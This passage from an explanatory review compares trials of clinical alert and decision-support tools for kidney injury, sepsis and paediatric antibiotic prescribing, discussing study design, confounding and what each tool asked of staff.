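| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

At the rate without alerts, about 32 of the 379 patients at the non-teaching hospitals would have died, but 27 more did. The researchers checked whether extra fluids, drugs, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts explained the additional deaths, and none did. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important problems or pushed them to act when nothing was needed.

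The finding could also be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and trying enough divisions will eventually produce a striking difference. However, the death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals in the previous two years, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, but it is still a good reason to report deaths for each hospital and to have someone independent review them during the trial.

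A later pooled analysis of 13 studies, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), was less alarming. It found no reduction in deaths with kidney alerts, but kidney injury worsened in fewer patients.

### Sepsis screening on Saudi wards

The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can reduce deaths comes from a trial in Saudi Arabia. The alert used qSOFA, a short rule based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, rather than machine learning. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's published plan, describes a stepped-wedge design with 45 wards. The alert ran silently in every ward at first, and every two months the researchers switched it on in five more wards, in random order, until all 45 had it.

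The alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it in the record. The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the adjusted risk of such a death was about 15% lower with the alert.

The relative reduction is similar to the one for TREWS, but it rests on a better comparison. Wards got the alert in random order, so keen doctors and easily recognised patients could not all end up in one group. The trial's weak point is its timing. It began in October 2019, and under the plan only ten of the 45 wards would have had the alert when the pandemic arrived in March 2020, so most of the patients with the alert came after that. The researchers had to use statistical adjustment to separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the date, and the result depends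 on how well they did it.

The result also can't be credited to the rule alone, because an alert that a nurse and a doctor must both acknowledge changes how they communicate. That change might help even if the rule identifies patients only moderately well.

### Fewer antibiotics in Rwanda

Some tools are meant mainly to change a decision without making patients worse. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, studied one such tool at 32 Rwandan health centres. Nurses used a tablet that guided them through each sick child's history, examination, tests and treatment. The programme also supplied blood-oxygen monitors, blood tests for anaemia and inflammation, and regular mentoring based on each centre's prescribing figures.

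Sixteen centres used the tool from the start, and the other 16 gave ordinary care for five months before adopting it. The researchers chose the groups by location and tried to balance them, but did not randomise. Nurses prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of visits with the tool and 70.5% without it.

These figures exclude visits in which the nurse never completed the record, about a quarter of those at centres with the tool and a third at the others. If every child in an incomplete visit received antibiotics, the rates would be 43.3% at centres with the tool and 80.0% at the others. In the worst case for the tool, in which only the incomplete visits at its own centres led to antibiotics, the rates would be 43.3% and 47.8%. Centres with the tool therefore had the lower rate even in the worst case, but the size of the difference is less certain.

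It is harder to say whether the children did equally well. The researchers had decided in advance that up to 30% more treatment failures would be acceptable, and the results stayed within that limit. But among all children followed up, 13.7% of those seen at centres with the tool had not improved after a week, compared with 12.9% at the other centres, and the adjusted difference was statistically significant. Hospital admission rates were 1.9% at centres with the tool and 1.1% at the others.

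Kulinkina and colleagues suggest that children at the first group of centres may have been sicker to begin with, because admissions did not clearly rise when the second group adopted the tool. That is true of visits with completed records, but among all the children followed up, admissions also rose in the second group, from 1.1% to 1.5%, an increase that was just significant after adjustment. Some of these admissions may have been beneficial, since the oxygen readings could have revealed serious illness that nurses would have missed without them. The conclusion that the tool did not compromise recovery is probably right for most children, but the paper states it more firmly than the data allow.

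Randomised trials of similar tools have had different results. In Tanzania, *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* reports antibiotics in 37.3% of observed visits with the tool and 76.4% without it. In Cambodia, *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports 56.1% with the tool and 60.5% without it, which is not a significant difference. When the Cambodian tool did not recommend antibiotics, clinicians still prescribed them to 45.6% of patients. The Rwandan and Tanzanian programmes both included mentoring, which may have helped nurses to trust the advice. But the Cambodian estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large reduction.

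### What each tool asked of staff

| Tool | How researchers formed the groups | What staff had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Randomised clinicians | Read the comments and decide whether to change the plan | Better notes, no clear change in treatment failure |
| TREWS | Compared quick and slow responses | Open a page in the record and judge whether the patient had sepsis | Fewer deaths after a quick response |
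| Kidney alert | Randomised patients | Agree or disagree with the diagnosis; tests were optional | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Saudi sepsis alert | Randomised the order of wards | Nurse and doctor both acknowledge the alert | Fewer deaths |
| Rwandan tablet | Chose health centres by location | Follow the steps throughout the visit and do extra tests | Far fewer antibiotics, some doubt about safety |

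Tools may work better when they require a definite response. The Rwandan tablet required the most and changed prescribing more than any other tool, while the kidney alert required the least and did no good. The Saudi alert fits this pattern less well, because acknowledging a message takes little effort.

The illnesses also differ in how easily they can be treated. A doctor who recognises sepsis can give antibiotics at once, but acute kidney injury has many causes and no single treatment, so even a perfect alert for it might save few lives. Five studies with different patients, countries and outcomes can't separate these explanations.

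Wider reviews don't help much with this question. Ceccarelli and colleagues collected 54 randomised trials of health AI. Forty had positive results on their own main measure, but those measures ranged from finding polyps to scores on a depression questionnaire. The review lists only four of the trials as randomising groups, such as clinics or wards.

A fairer test would keep the illness the same and change the alert's advice. The kidney researchers came close to this in a later randomised trial with more than 5,000 participants. Their alert named drugs the patient was taking that could damage the kidneys, so the clinician had something specific to stop. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs, and that one subgroup of patients did better. The change in prescribing supports giving specific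 advice. Another trial is needed to confirm the benefit to patients, since a good result in one subgroup is as likely to be due to chance as a bad one.
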